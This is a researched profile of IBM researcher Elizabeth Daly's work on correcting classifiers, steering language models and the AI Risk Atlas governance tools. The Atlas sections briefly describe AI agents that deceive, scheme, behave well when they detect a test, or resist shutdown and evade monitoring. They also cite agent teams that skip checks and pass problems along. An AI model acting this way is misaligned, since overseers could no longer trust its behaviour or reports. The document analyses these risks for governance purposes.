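# Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research: the AI Risk Atlas, Granite Guardian and tools for AI governance

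## Elizabeth Daly's career and her research on AI that people can correct and steer

Elizabeth M. Daly is a computer scientist at IBM Research in Dublin, where she leads the Interactive AI group. She studies how people can see what an AI system is doing, correct it when it is wrong, and check it before they rely on it. She began this work with classifiers and now works mostly on language models and the tools organisations need to manage them.

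A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A language model learns patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A detector, such as one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, is a model that estimates whether a prompt or answer shows a given risk. A risk taxonomy, such as IBM's AI Risk Atlas, organises and defines the ways an AI system can cause harm. AI governance means the rules, checks and records by which an organisation decides whether and how to use an AI system.

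Daly received her doctorate in computer science from Trinity College Dublin in 2007. Her thesis dealt with networks of mobile devices that seldom have a continuous connection, so a message can move on only when two devices come into contact. She used social network analysis, the study of who has ties to whom, to decide which device should carry the message next. She then held a postdoctoral post at IBM's research centre for social software in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before moving to the company's Dublin laboratory, according to her biography in Politecnico di Torino's announcement of her seminar, *Building an Ecosystem for Responsible, Trustworthy Governance of AI Solutions*. IBM has also named her a Master Inventor.

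*Spotlight on Elizabeth Daly* (2026), a profile from the European AI research network ELLIS, lists her title in March 2026 as Senior Technical Staff Member. It describes her team's subject as "bidirectional" AI, in which the system and the user influence each other. Nearly all of this research is teamwork. Of the IBM studies below, she is first author of the 2021 paper on correcting classifiers and a co-author of the rest.

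### Correcting a classifier by editing its rules

A classifier trained on past decisions goes out of date when the policy behind those decisions changes. Relabeling the old records is slow, and waiting for enough new ones takes even longer. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) proposed letting a person who knows the new policy correct the system directly, without retraining.

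The method first uses a separate algorithm to explain the classifier. This algorithm examines the classifier's outputs and produces short if-then rules that approximate them, one set for each category. The user sees a matching rule with each prediction and can add a condition, delete one, move a threshold or change the label. The system then stores the old rule, the edited rule and a small function that alters the input for any case that falls between the two rules.

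Suppose a lender's model tends to approve applicants who earn more than 40,000 and have spent more than three years in their job, and the system shows a loan officer a rule with those two conditions. The lender then lowers the job requirement to one year, so the officer edits the rule. The next applicant earns 45,000 and has been in her job for two years. The model still reflects the old policy and rejects her. Because she meets the edited rule but not the original one, the system changes her two years to four, just past the old threshold, and runs the altered application through the model again. If the model now approves it, her short time in the job was the obstacle, and she gets the loan.

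Suppose the answer is still "refuse", perhaps because she has missed several payments. Daly and colleagues offer two settings. Under a soft constraint, the system returns the model's second answer, so the refusal stands. Under a hard constraint, it returns the label in the edited rule regardless of the model's output, which suits a legal requirement. The soft constraint differs from a simple filter because it runs the model a second time. A simple filter would approve everyone the new rule covers, including people who have missed payments.

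The team tested this "overlay" on four public datasets: tic-tac-toe positions (958 cases), banknotes (1,372), breast tumours (569) and a bank's marketing calls (45,211). No people took part; a simulated user supplied the corrections, using rules that an algorithm had learned from each full dataset. This is a generous stand-in for an expert, because the full dataset includes the fifth that the team held back for testing.

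In the first experiment, the model started with 20% of the data and retrained after each additional 20%. The team repeated this 50 times with different shuffles of the data. Between retrainings, soft corrections did better than the model alone, and on most datasets they also beat hard corrections. Hard corrections did better on tic-tac-toe, where outcomes follow from fixed rules and a system that simply obeys those rules does best.

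In the other two experiments, the team tested when corrections stop being a substitute for data. When they froze the overlay's model after training it on the first 20% of the data, the overlay lost little performance on banknotes, but a retrained model overtook it at once on tic-tac-toe. They then started with a model trained on only 2% of the data and compared the overlay with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most useful cases for a person to label and retrains after each batch. Soft constraints soon fell behind active learning, while hard constraints pulled ahead of it. This makes sense because soft constraints rely on a second prediction from the model, which is worth little when the model was trained on so little data. Daly and colleagues suggest that a widening gap between the soft and hard answers could show an organisation when to retrain.

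The overlay leaves the model unchanged. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Daly co-authored, describes the overlay as a short-term patch that becomes hard to maintain as rules accumulate. Its alternative is to write the edited rules into the training data. If the data's owner allows it, the user can first relabel or remove old records that contradict a rule. FROTE then looks for records that satisfy the rule, loosening its conditions if it finds fewer than six. It creates synthetic records partway between each of these and one of its five nearest neighbours, makes sure they meet the full rule, and gives them the rule's label. After each batch it retrains the model and keeps the batch only if a combined score improves. The score measures agreement with the rules on the cases they cover and ordinary predictive performance on all others. The process ends after a set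 number of rounds, or once the synthetic records reach a set share of the original data, which was half in most of the experiments.

In the loan example, FROTE would add made-up applicants who meet the new rule, all labeled "approve". Missed payments would count for less than under a soft constraint, unless the user wrote a rule that gives only a probability of approval, which FROTE also permits.

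Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight datasets with three kinds of classifier. It did better than relabelling alone, and the gain was largest when the original data contained no examples of the new rule. They also compared it with the 2021 overlay. On breast-tumour and mushroom data, FROTE raised the combined score by between 0.009 and 0.041, depending on the classifier. The soft overlay changed the score little (by between −0.017 and +0.006), and the hard overlay lowered it by 0.15 to 0.24.

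The comparison probably overstates FROTE's advantage over the overlay. To simulate user feedback, the researchers randomly altered rules that described a model, reversing operators and swapping values. Many of the resulting rules were far from anything the model had learned, and the overlay is known to do badly on such rules. A loan officer who moves one threshold makes a much smaller change. Neither study had loan officers or other experts use the system, so while both show that edited rules can change a model's predictions, they don't show whether people would edit the rules well.

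### Finding out who a change affects

Anyone who makes such an edit needs to know where the new model differs from the old one, because two models can be equally accurate and still treat some people differently. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021), which Daly co-authored, compared models through rules. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023), which she also co-authored, introduced a more flexible version. It approximates both models with a pair of decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions. The trees share their first questions and separate only where one of the models has become simple enough to approximate on its own. Where the trees give different answers for the same kind of case, the path to that point becomes a readable rule. An invented example is "the models disagree on applicants under 30 with no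 savings".

Across 13 datasets, with two pairs of models for each, the joint tree needed an average of about 21 rules to describe the disagreements, compared with about 337 for two separate trees. This made the rules much easier to read. Precision, the share of predicted disagreements that were real, hardly changed. Recall, the share of real disagreements that the method found, was 23% lower on average and sometimes very poor. For one pair of credit-risk models that disagreed on 17% of cases, the joint tree found only 6% of those disagreements, so an auditor could not treat its rules as a complete list.

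Haldar and colleagues finished with a case from advertising, in which a fairness correction had targeted people who did not own their homes. The original model already predicted too many purchases for this group. The joint tree showed that the correction made this error worse for non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, because the corrected model predicted purchases where the original had not.

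*Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, a workshop paper by Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023) with Daly as third of four authors, is about side effects of this kind. Bias mitigation usually aims to improve a group measure, such as the ratio between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. The team applied seven mitigation methods to three datasets, covering job applicants, census incomes and bank customers. They sorted people by whether the final prediction was the same as, better than or worse than the true outcome, and trained a decision tree to describe each set. The share of people whose prediction was worse ranged from 5.7% to 21.1%. Reject option classification, which revises the predictions a model is least sure of, did the least harm. The team concluded from these figures that every method harms some people "solely on account of mitigation efforts".

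The figures do not support so strong a claim. The team compared the corrected predictions with the true outcomes rather than with the predictions before correction, which would be the natural comparison. The "worse" column therefore includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes. On the bank data, the uncorrected model was already wrong about 10% of customers, and the error rate was still about 10% after six of the seven methods, so mitigation may have harmed hardly anyone there. The job data give better evidence of harm. One method, learning fair representations, raised the error rate from 16.9% to 33.1%, which means that at least 16 applicants in 100 received a wrong prediction where the original model had been right. Some methods also failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve. On the census data, one of them moved the ratio between the groups from 0.55 to 0.39, when the ideal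 is 1.

The rules that describe the disadvantaged group are even less reliable. One picks out applicants to a particular company who speak no foreign language, play rugby and have a bachelor's degree with a middling grade. It comes from a tree whose precision for this group was 33.9%.

Later work by others supports the general concern. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that existing methods substantially reduced the rate of favourable decisions for the privileged group in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and substantially raised it for the unprivileged group in 37.5% to 84.4%. Whether the reduction counts as a harm depends on whether the privileged group's earlier advantage was fair, which error rates cannot determine. Language models show a related pattern. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), attempts to reduce racial bias lowered a combined score for language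 quality and lack of stereotype by 1.70 points on race and by 3.20 points on professions, which they did not target.

### Conversation and persona in language models

With a language model there is no short list of rules for a user to edit. People influence it mostly through conversation, so it helps to know what a good conversation consists of. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, a group that included Daly, went back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described the maxims that cooperative speakers follow. They took over his four:

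- Quantity: give enough information and leave out needless detail.
- Quality: say what is true and what you believe.
- Relevance: address what the other person said and stay on the topic.
- Manner: be clear, and suit the language to the listener.

They then added two of their own. Benevolence requires a speaker to avoid harm and decline harmful requests. Transparency requires a speaker to be open about the limits of its knowledge, what it can and cannot do, and any subject it will not discuss. The case for transparency rests largely on how companies train these models. Human raters have tended to mark down "I don't know" even when it is the accurate answer, such as when a model is asked to name its favourite island.

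Others had already extended Grice's maxims to machines. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), a study of Amazon's Alexa by Laura Panfili and colleagues, proposed a maxim of priority, under which the human's turn comes first. Miehling and colleagues apply one set of maxims to both the person and the machine, though they accept that honesty must be tested differently in each.

They tested whether language models could recognise a breach of the maxims, reasoning that a model has to interpret a maxim before it can follow it. Two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mixtral labelled 1,000 excerpts from conversations between people and an AI assistant, judging each one against 12 requirements. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the excerpts by hand as a check.

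One kind of fault in a conversation affected the models' verdicts on others. In one excerpt, a user asks which wires to cut to mess with a car's engine, and the assistant explains. The larger Llama model marked the reply as off topic, though it was plainly on topic, and based its explanation on the harm the advice might do. The model's accuracy on all 12 requirements was lowest for conversations in which it had judged that an assistant went along with something harmful.

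This matters for LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model labels or scores text, often the output of other models. A judge that cannot separate harm from relevance gives misleading relevance scores. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on 50 reference labels from two men under 40, and the models tested are now more than two years old. The authors also caution that their idea of good conversation is a Western one. The result is best read as a record of how safety training affected some models in 2024, and as a reason to run the same check on any model used as a judge today.

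That year, Daly also worked with Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) on *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, which examined how far a prompt alone can change the persona a model expresses. Their motive was pluralism, the idea that one model should be able to represent many value systems instead of a single average preference. They chose prompts because most users cannot retrain a model or access its internal workings.

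The benchmark uses a public collection of statements, each tied to one end of a trait such as agreeableness or political liberalism. The researchers put some of these statements in the model's standing instructions as principles to follow. They then show the model other statements on the same trait and ask, yes or no, whether it would say them. Each answer counts for or against the trait, with more weight for statements that express it clearly. The tally gives a probability distribution, which is the model's profile on that trait. The researchers record one profile without steering and others with increasing numbers of principles in the instructions.

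To turn profiles into a score, they define a ceiling, the profile of a model that gives every answer in the desired direction, and a floor, the profile of one that gives every answer against it. Distances between profiles are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The steerability index is then:

(distance from baseline to ceiling − distance from steered profile to ceiling) ÷ distance from floor to ceiling

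In a simplified example with invented numbers, if a model answers in the agreeable direction 70% of the time without steering and 90% of the time with five principles in the prompt, its distance to the ceiling falls from 30 points to 10. On a 100-point range, that gives an index of 0.2. The index would be negative if the prompt had pushed the model the wrong way. Because this model starts at 70%, it can never score above 0.3 towards agreeableness, but it could score up to 0.7 in the opposite direction. A low index may therefore mean that the model is hard to steer with a prompt or that it had little room to move, and a reader needs the baseline to tell which.

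Miehling and colleagues found that many of the models they tested in 2024 had a baseline that leaned to one side, and many were easier to push one way than the other, so their overall steerability was limited. More sophisticated models tended to be easier to steer. Models have changed a great deal since then, and these findings describe the generation that was tested. The method also has a limitation that still applies to newer models. It records which statements a model endorses, and a model that agrees it is "thorough and careful" may still do careless work.

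The 2024 benchmark covered only steering by prompt. Daly was twelfth of 13 authors on *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which released AISteer360, an open-source library that covers four ways to steer a model. A developer can change the prompt, the model's weights or architecture, its internal activations and attention while it runs, or the procedure it uses to generate output. The library's common interface lets developers combine methods, such as a prompt with a change to the activations, and compare the combinations on the same task.

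## The AI Risk Atlas and the mapping between lists of AI risks

Before an organisation can correct or steer an AI system, it has to decide which harms to look for. The AI Risk Atlas is IBM's list of these harms. It grew out of *Foundation models: Opportunities, risks and mitigations*, a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board about the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. IBM Research already had software for measuring unfairness, poor explanations and privacy leaks in older kinds of models, but it did not cover prompt attacks or invented facts. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) write that people had begun to identify risks faster than anyone could measure them.

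Daly and her co-authors wanted the Atlas to give companies a shared vocabulary and help them work out which risks matter for a particular use. They also hoped it would show researchers which risks still lacked a test. The paper lists its 20 authors alphabetically, so it does not show which parts are Daly's.

### How the Atlas sorts risks

The Atlas first sorts risks by where they originate. The March 2025 version of the paper has four origins: training data, inference (the stage at which a finished model processes a request), output, and non-technical matters such as law and governance. The July 2025 version adds a fifth, agentic, for AI agents, which take actions such as running code or changing a database. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, list the same five in their October 2026 survey of risk taxonomies. The counts in the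 July 2025 paper add up to 95 entries:

| Origin | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | Unrepresentative data |
| Inference | 18 | Prompt injection attack |
| Output | 21 | Hallucination |
| Non-technical | 18 | Lack of testing diversity |
| Agentic | 22 | Redundant actions |

IBM's web pages changed more slowly. Its public list, the *AI risk atlas*, had four categories in February 2025, and an IBM project page still described four in March 2026.

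Within each origin, IBM groups the entries by dimension, such as privacy, fairness or robustness. The same dimension can appear under several origins. Privacy, for example, has entries under training data, inference, output and agentic AI, because a system can leak personal information at any of those points.

Each entry also has a tag. A "traditional" risk applies to older models as well as generative ones, an "amplified" risk gets worse with generative AI, and a "specific" risk is new with generative AI. For example, decision bias is traditional, while prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the text a model receives, is specific. A bank that already checks its credit models can use the tags to see which risks are new to it. The July 2025 version adds two more tags, one for risks that agents amplify and one for risks that only agents have.

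In the atlas's entry for hallucination, IBM defines the risk as content that is factually inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". IBM lists its origin as output and its dimension as robustness, and tags it as specific to generative AI. In a note, IBM explains that the risk matters because false output can mislead people and spread further when they reuse it in other work. The entry also includes two related risks from other lists, "confabulation" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and "overreliance" from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

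The definition combines two different faults. A model that summarises a contract and invents a clause has contradicted its input. This is a failure of groundedness, meaning that the supplied documents do not support the answer. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle from memory has made a factual error with no document involved, and a groundedness check won't catch it. The definition also does not clearly cover a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data, although the user still receives a false answer.

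### Risk Atlas Nexus and its links

Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM has since renamed AI Atlas Nexus, is open-source software that holds several AI risk taxonomies and a crosswalk, a set of recorded links between matching or related risks in different taxonomies. It is meant to save a company that has classified its systems under NIST's scheme from starting again when a customer asks about OWASP's.

The software is built on an ontology, a formal scheme of the kinds of things in a field and the relations allowed between them. These kinds include AI systems, risks, evaluations and risk controls, which can be manual actions or detectors such as a Granite Guardian model. The ontology gives all the taxonomies one format, and the software stores their contents in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. In designing the ontology, IBM reused AIRO, an AI risk ontology that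 Golpayegani and two colleagues published in 2022. Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin cite this as evidence that AIRO is useful in industry.

The links between risks come in several types. The examples below are from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, which shows the software running in November 2025 with 556 risks loaded:

- **Exact:** the two entries mean the same thing. IBM's "impact on the environment" is an exact match for NIST's "environmental impacts".
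- **Close:** the meanings are similar enough to swap in some settings. IBM's "toxic output" is a close match for NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content".
- **Broad:** the other entry is wider. An evasion attack, which slightly alters an input to make a model fail, falls under NIST's "information security". A narrow match is the same relation in the opposite direction.
- **Related:** the entries have something in common, but neither can stand in for the other.

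By these standards, IBM's "hallucination" and NIST's "confabulation" look like a close match at best. NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated false content that may mislead users. NIST therefore compares the answer with the truth, whereas IBM compares it with the training data or input. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is confabulating by NIST's definition but may not be hallucinating by IBM's. Conversely, if a company supplies a document with the wrong price and the model answers with the right one, the true answer could count as a hallucination by IBM's definition because it contradicts the input.

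HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, treats confabulation and hallucination as related but distinct. It regards confabulation as almost always unwanted, and hallucination as often a feature of systems whose output involves chance. OWASP's "overreliance" differs more, because it concerns the person who trusts a false answer. IBM has a separate entry for that, "over- or under-reliance".

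One-to-one matches are rare because the lists sort risks in different ways. IBM sorts them by origin. The AI Risk Repository, a large collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has one taxonomy based on the kind of harm and another based on its cause. The causal taxonomy covers whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. In the November 2025 data, "toxic output" has two close matches and 11 related ones. Three of the 11 are MIT's causal categories. One of these, for harms caused by an AI system, is also linked to hallucination, copyright infringement and environmental damage, so it doesn't help someone looking for an equivalent of "toxic output".

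The links are still useful because different taxonomies come with different resources. IBM's record for "toxic output" lists no recommended actions, but users can follow its links to two close matches from NIST, which list 30 and 14 concrete actions.

That also makes a bad link harmful. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains that contributors can write links by hand or use an experimental feature that suggests them, either by comparing the meanings of definitions numerically or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM calls human verification "essential" before anyone adds the results to the graph.

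The mappings appear to contain some mistakes. The November 2025 data lists IBM's "human exploitation" as a narrow match for NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which would make human exploitation a special case of abusive content. But IBM's entry is about poor pay and working conditions for the people who help train AI models. A company worried about those workers could follow the link and find advice on abusive imagery. Another link relates violent crime to Granite Guardian's groundedness category. Two bad links are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are reason enough to read both definitions before relying on a match.

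### Use of the Nexus

By early 2026 the Nexus included nine taxonomies and a public demo. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a system paper with Daly as third of five authors, describes a user who wants a medical chatbot to assess patients' symptoms. The user enters an intent, a short plain-language description of what the system is for, then picks a taxonomy and a language model to act as judge. The demo returns a list of possible risks. If the user selects "confabulation", it shows NIST's definition, related risks from other lists, controls and benchmarks, with a small diagram of the links. The user can download the result for colleagues or developers.

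Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the demo, positive informal feedback from users, and strong customer interest after a trial integration with one of IBM's main products. This is evidence of curiosity and perhaps of demand, but it does not show that the list of risks was right or that anyone used it to make a decision. The paper includes no test in which experts check the suggested risks, and no comparison with an ordinary checklist. The team could have run a small version of either with the medical chatbot.

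Outside evidence is thin as well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the software in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists, and its entry for the software, *Risk Atlas Nexus*, has no submitted use cases. IBM reports in *Concepts*, a page of the project's documentation, that many of its business customers have used the Atlas to think through their risks, but it gives no names or results.

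IBM also works on AI safety tools through the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that it launched with Meta in December 2023. The Alliance's trust and safety work aims to produce benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted tools, which is similar to the Nexus's purpose. The papers on the Atlas and the Nexus describe no role for Daly or her group in the Alliance.

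### How good the list is

The MIT repository is the obvious comparison for coverage. Golpayegani and colleagues count 1,725 risks in it from 74 existing frameworks, about 18 times as many entries as the Atlas has. That ratio is little evidence of quality, and the categories are a better basis for comparison, because MIT's researchers collected risks from other people's lists and many of those overlap.

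MIT has one category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals or values, and another for systems with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons development, cyberattack, manipulation and self-replication. The Atlas covers the first subject mainly in a single entry, "misaligned actions". Bagehorn and colleagues use this entry for agents that apply a learned goal wrongly in a new situation, deceive or scheme to reach their goal, or give up their values to cooperate with another agent. They also include biased choice of tools and use of an agent outside its intended purpose.

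These problems need different tests and remedies. The last is usually a person's decision, and access rules may prevent it. Scheming is much harder to find, because an agent that deceives its users may also behave well when it detects a test. IBM explains in one sentence that misaligned actions matter because they can harm people. No entry specifically covers an agent that resists shutdown or evades monitoring.

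The atlas's closest entry to dangerous capabilities is "dangerous use", which covers people who use a model solely to cause harm. The entry includes a warning that training data may contain information about harming others, but it does not mention biological weapons or any other particular threat. A company that trains a powerful model needs to know what the model could do before anyone tries to misuse it. Most of IBM's customers are probably adapting or deploying models rather than building the most powerful ones, so this gap matters less to them. The weak coverage of loss of control is harder to excuse, because those customers are giving agents access to code and company data.

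The Nexus partly makes up for this by including NIST's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a similar one from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. But the demo checks a use against one taxonomy at a time, so a user who picks the Atlas starts with a list that has the same gaps.

Some of the Atlas's entries also overlap, partly by design. Five entries across four origins cover confidential information: one each for training data, prompts and output, and two for agents, which might share it with users or with other tools. Separate entries make sense because the fixes differ. A company can remove secrets from training data, warn staff not to paste them into prompts, filter the model's answers, and limit what an agent can open.

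Other overlaps look like editing mistakes. In the July 2025 paper, "AI agents' impact on human agency" appears twice with almost the same text, once as an agentic risk and once as a non-technical one. "Lack of training data transparency" and "lack of data transparency" both concern poor records of where data came from and how developers prepared it. The 95 entries therefore cover fewer than 95 distinct risks.

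The entry for "extraction attack" had a more serious error. In an extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it. The March 2025 version instead defined it as an attribute inference attack, in which someone tries to uncover sensitive facts about people in the training data. Bagehorn and colleagues corrected this in July. The Nexus can give these definitions to a language model to identify which risks apply, so with the March wording, a company worried about theft of its model could have received a warning about its customers' privacy.

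### Risks that arise between agents

Even a complete list of risks with perfect definitions might miss harms that arise from how parts of a system interact. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (February 2025), a position paper by Miehling and colleagues, including Daly, argues that AI developers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks of systems built from them. An agent that acts and sees the results can learn about cause and effect in ways its underlying model could not on its own. Several fairly simple agents may also do things together that none of them can do alone. The paper therefore treats the whole system of agents, people and surroundings as the unit to study.

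Suppose one agent writes software, a second reviews it and a manager approves the release. The first agent works quickly because it expects a review. The second checks only for style errors because it assumes the first has run the security tests. The manager approves the release because the two agents agree. All three do their assigned jobs reasonably well, but the company still releases unsafe software. An assessor who tested either agent alone might find nothing wrong.

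The Atlas includes risks that arise from interactions, such as people trusting agents too much, attackers exploiting misplaced trust between parts of a system, and attacks on the tools and other agents that an agent depends on. But it has no way to show how one risk leads to another. The risk records in IBM's quickstart have fields for matching risks, detectors and recommended actions, but none for a risk that causes or worsens another. In the software example, the manager's over-reliance makes harmful code more likely to reach customers, but the Atlas would list the two risks without showing that connection.

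The position paper draws on research from several fields but does not test its claim on a working team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) provides some of that evidence. It found that teams of agents could behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, and that diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in a team made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. This is close to what the systems argument predicts, since the fault grows when the agents work together. The Atlas has no entry for diffusion of responsibility among agents. Its entry "Accountability of AI agent actions" sounds similar but concerns how people assign blame after something goes wrong.

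The study also gives a reason to keep lists. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, as did a written safety specification from the team's coordinator, while putting the agents in a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not. IBM could now add "diffusion of responsibility between agents" to the Atlas and link it to the two remedies that worked. But researchers had to run the whole team and compare it with a single agent on the same work to find the problem, because the Atlas could not have revealed it. A company that deploys several agents together would need to make the same comparison.

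## The Usage Governance Advisor: from a described use to risks, tests and safeguards

A company with a list like the Atlas still has to work out which entries apply to the system it wants to build. Toxic language is a serious risk in a chatbot but hardly matters in a program that copies dates from invoices. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and other IBM colleagues of Daly's (2025) note that the same model's false summary of a film review does little harm, while its false summary of a contract could do a lot. They observe that researchers have done a lot of work on listing risks and testing for them, but much less on choosing which risks matter for a particular use.

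The Usage Governance Advisor is IBM's attempt to automate that choice and the steps that follow. In *Usage Governance Advisor*, Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024) present it as a proof of concept in which software makes proposals and a person confirms or changes them.

### From intent to stored report

Their example, as in the Nexus demo, is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. Here it also gives advice based on their history and current condition. The developers enter this description as the intent. A language model then fills in a compliance questionnaire that staff would otherwise complete by hand. The questions, which take an answer from a fixed list, a yes or no, or free text, cover topics such as the type of task, the expected input and whether personal information is involved. To guide the model, the prompt includes worked examples, some with the reasoning behind the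 answer.

The developers check the result. For the chatbot, the system proposes "generation" as the task, and they can confirm it or choose another.

Next, a language model acting as a judge connects the answers to risks in the Atlas and decides whether each answer makes a risk worse or better. It then rates each risk high, medium or low, using a prompt that contains the question, the answer, the definition of the risk and an average score from risk evaluations. In the published example, the training data includes personal information and the score is 52%. The model rates the risk "medium", largely because it treats 52% as moderate, and adds that the context could raise the level. But the prompt does not include the intent, so the model cannot consider that the system is for patients. This omission is odd in a tool built on the idea that use determines risk, though it would be easy to fix.

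The Advisor then searches its knowledge graph for benchmark results and recommends a model, with the scores as evidence. Once the developers accept a model, the system produces a risk report. It runs only the tests that match the priority risks, because running every available test for every use would be impractical.

For the chatbot, the report lists "toxic output" as a risk, explains why it matters and shows the model's scores for social bias and safety. It may recommend a guardrail, which filters harmful text while the chatbot is running. The Advisor can repeat a test with the guardrail on, so developers can see how much it helps.

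Other risks require human action. If nobody has demonstrated a model's limitations, for example, the Advisor recommends that the developers ask the provider for a demonstration and work out whether the limitations affect their use. They should then add guardrails and test again, and reconsider the use if the results are still poor. The developers can mark a risk as resolved only after they have implemented, documented and assessed the safeguard or action. The system stores the report, which they can use to explain the risks to nontechnical colleagues.

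### How the Advisor scores models

Safety tests use different scales, so the Advisor converts each result to a common one: 1 if it is above the average for a set of reference models, 0 if it is average and −1 if it is below. Facts such as a model's licence use a similar scale: 1 for known and acceptable, 0 for unknown and −1 for known and unacceptable. The Advisor uses these facts to filter the candidate models. It then averages the test results, weighting them by the customer's priorities.

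This conversion discards a lot of information. Suppose a hospital compares two models for its chatbot and treats any result within one point of the reference average as average. The numbers here are invented:

| Test | Weight | Reference average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 0.7 | 80% | 84% (scores 1) | 99% (scores 1) |
| Fair treatment | 0.3 | 90% | 92% (scores 1) | 90% (scores 0) |
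| Weighted score | | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Model A scores higher, even though it gives unsafe advice in 16 of every 100 test cases and Model B in only one. The conversion hides the 15-point difference in safety but keeps the two-point difference in fairness. With the same weights, the original percentages would have given Model B 96.3 and Model A 86.4.

The conversion also removes any absolute standard. Model A gets full marks for safe advice because the reference models are worse, but that doesn't show it is safe enough to advise patients. The Advisor shows users the underlying scores, so a careful reader could notice the problem. Customers can also set acceptance criteria for models, which could usefully include a minimum score on each critical test.

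### What the two evaluations measured

Daly and colleagues evaluated two parts of the system. For the questionnaire, a language model generated 42 intents with answers, and people checked the answers. A small IBM model, Granite 3 8B, then filled in the form. Its accuracy was:

| Question type | No examples | Worked examples | Worked examples and a choice of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropdown | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.915 |
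| Yes or no | 0.60 | 0.81 | not applicable |
| Free-form | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.905 |

Worked examples clearly helped. The last column is harder to interpret because the model could offer up to two options besides the correct answer, so its figures seem to show how often the right answer was on a short list. They would match real use only if people always picked the right answer from that list, and the team reports no trial with real users.

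The yes-or-no result is more worrying because about one answer in five was wrong. One of the questions on the form is whether the context includes personal information. For the medical chatbot, a wrong "no" to that question could remove privacy risks from the report unless the developers caught it. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than this one from 2024.

The second evaluation concerned the knowledge graph, which a language model fills with facts from technical documents, such as who made a model and what licence it has. The team compared several extraction methods against a list of facts that people had taken from one document, the model card for an IBM coding model. F1 combines precision, here the share of extracted facts that are on the list, with recall, the share of the list that the method found:

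F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. When another language model judged which facts matched, the best general method had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.88, for an F1 of 0.82. When the wording had to match exactly, the same method's precision fell to 0.17 and its recall to 0.48, for an F1 of 0.25.

Exact matching is too strict because it rejects a correct fact when the two linked items are in reverse order. But most of the 0.82 depends on the judge, and the team does not report how often a person agreed with its decisions. One model card is also a very small sample.

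Neither evaluation tested the Advisor's main output. The team did not compare the risks it identified or its severity ratings with those of medical or safety experts, or check whether organisations that used it deployed safer systems.

### A later test of whether a risk applies

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of risks more directly, with a different method. LITMUS takes a use and a risk from MIT's taxonomy and turns them into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a voice-command system for cars". It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence and uses FactReasoner, an IBM tool, to estimate whether the evidence supports each one. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, LITMUS counts the risk as relevant.

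The team used 200 real incidents, rewritten to describe each system before anything went wrong, and 120 pairs of a use and an irrelevant risk that ChatGPT had generated. LITMUS had an F1 of 0.91 whether the claim was that a risk applied or that it did not. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that the team used without the search, scored 0.92 on the first kind of claim and 0.87 on the second. A system that found a risk in every case would score 0.77.

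The counts that Tirupathi and colleagues report suggest that LITMUS is sensitive to how the claim is worded, although the researchers conclude that it is not. With the negative wording, the number of pairs it marked as risky fell from 229 to 188, a bigger change than the plain model's rise from 231 to 255. The F1 stayed the same because LITMUS raised fewer false alarms (11 instead of 33) but missed more real risks (23 instead of 4). Missed risks are more serious because they can end in harm, while false alarms waste some staff time.

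Some of the individual results are also questionable. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Given an anonymous description of the system, LITMUS found research on accurate house-price models and rejected the risk of inaccurate predictions. It also gave a probability of 0.98 that toxic content was a risk for software that analyses data on vehicle fleets, based on a general statement that text from public websites often contains toxic material.

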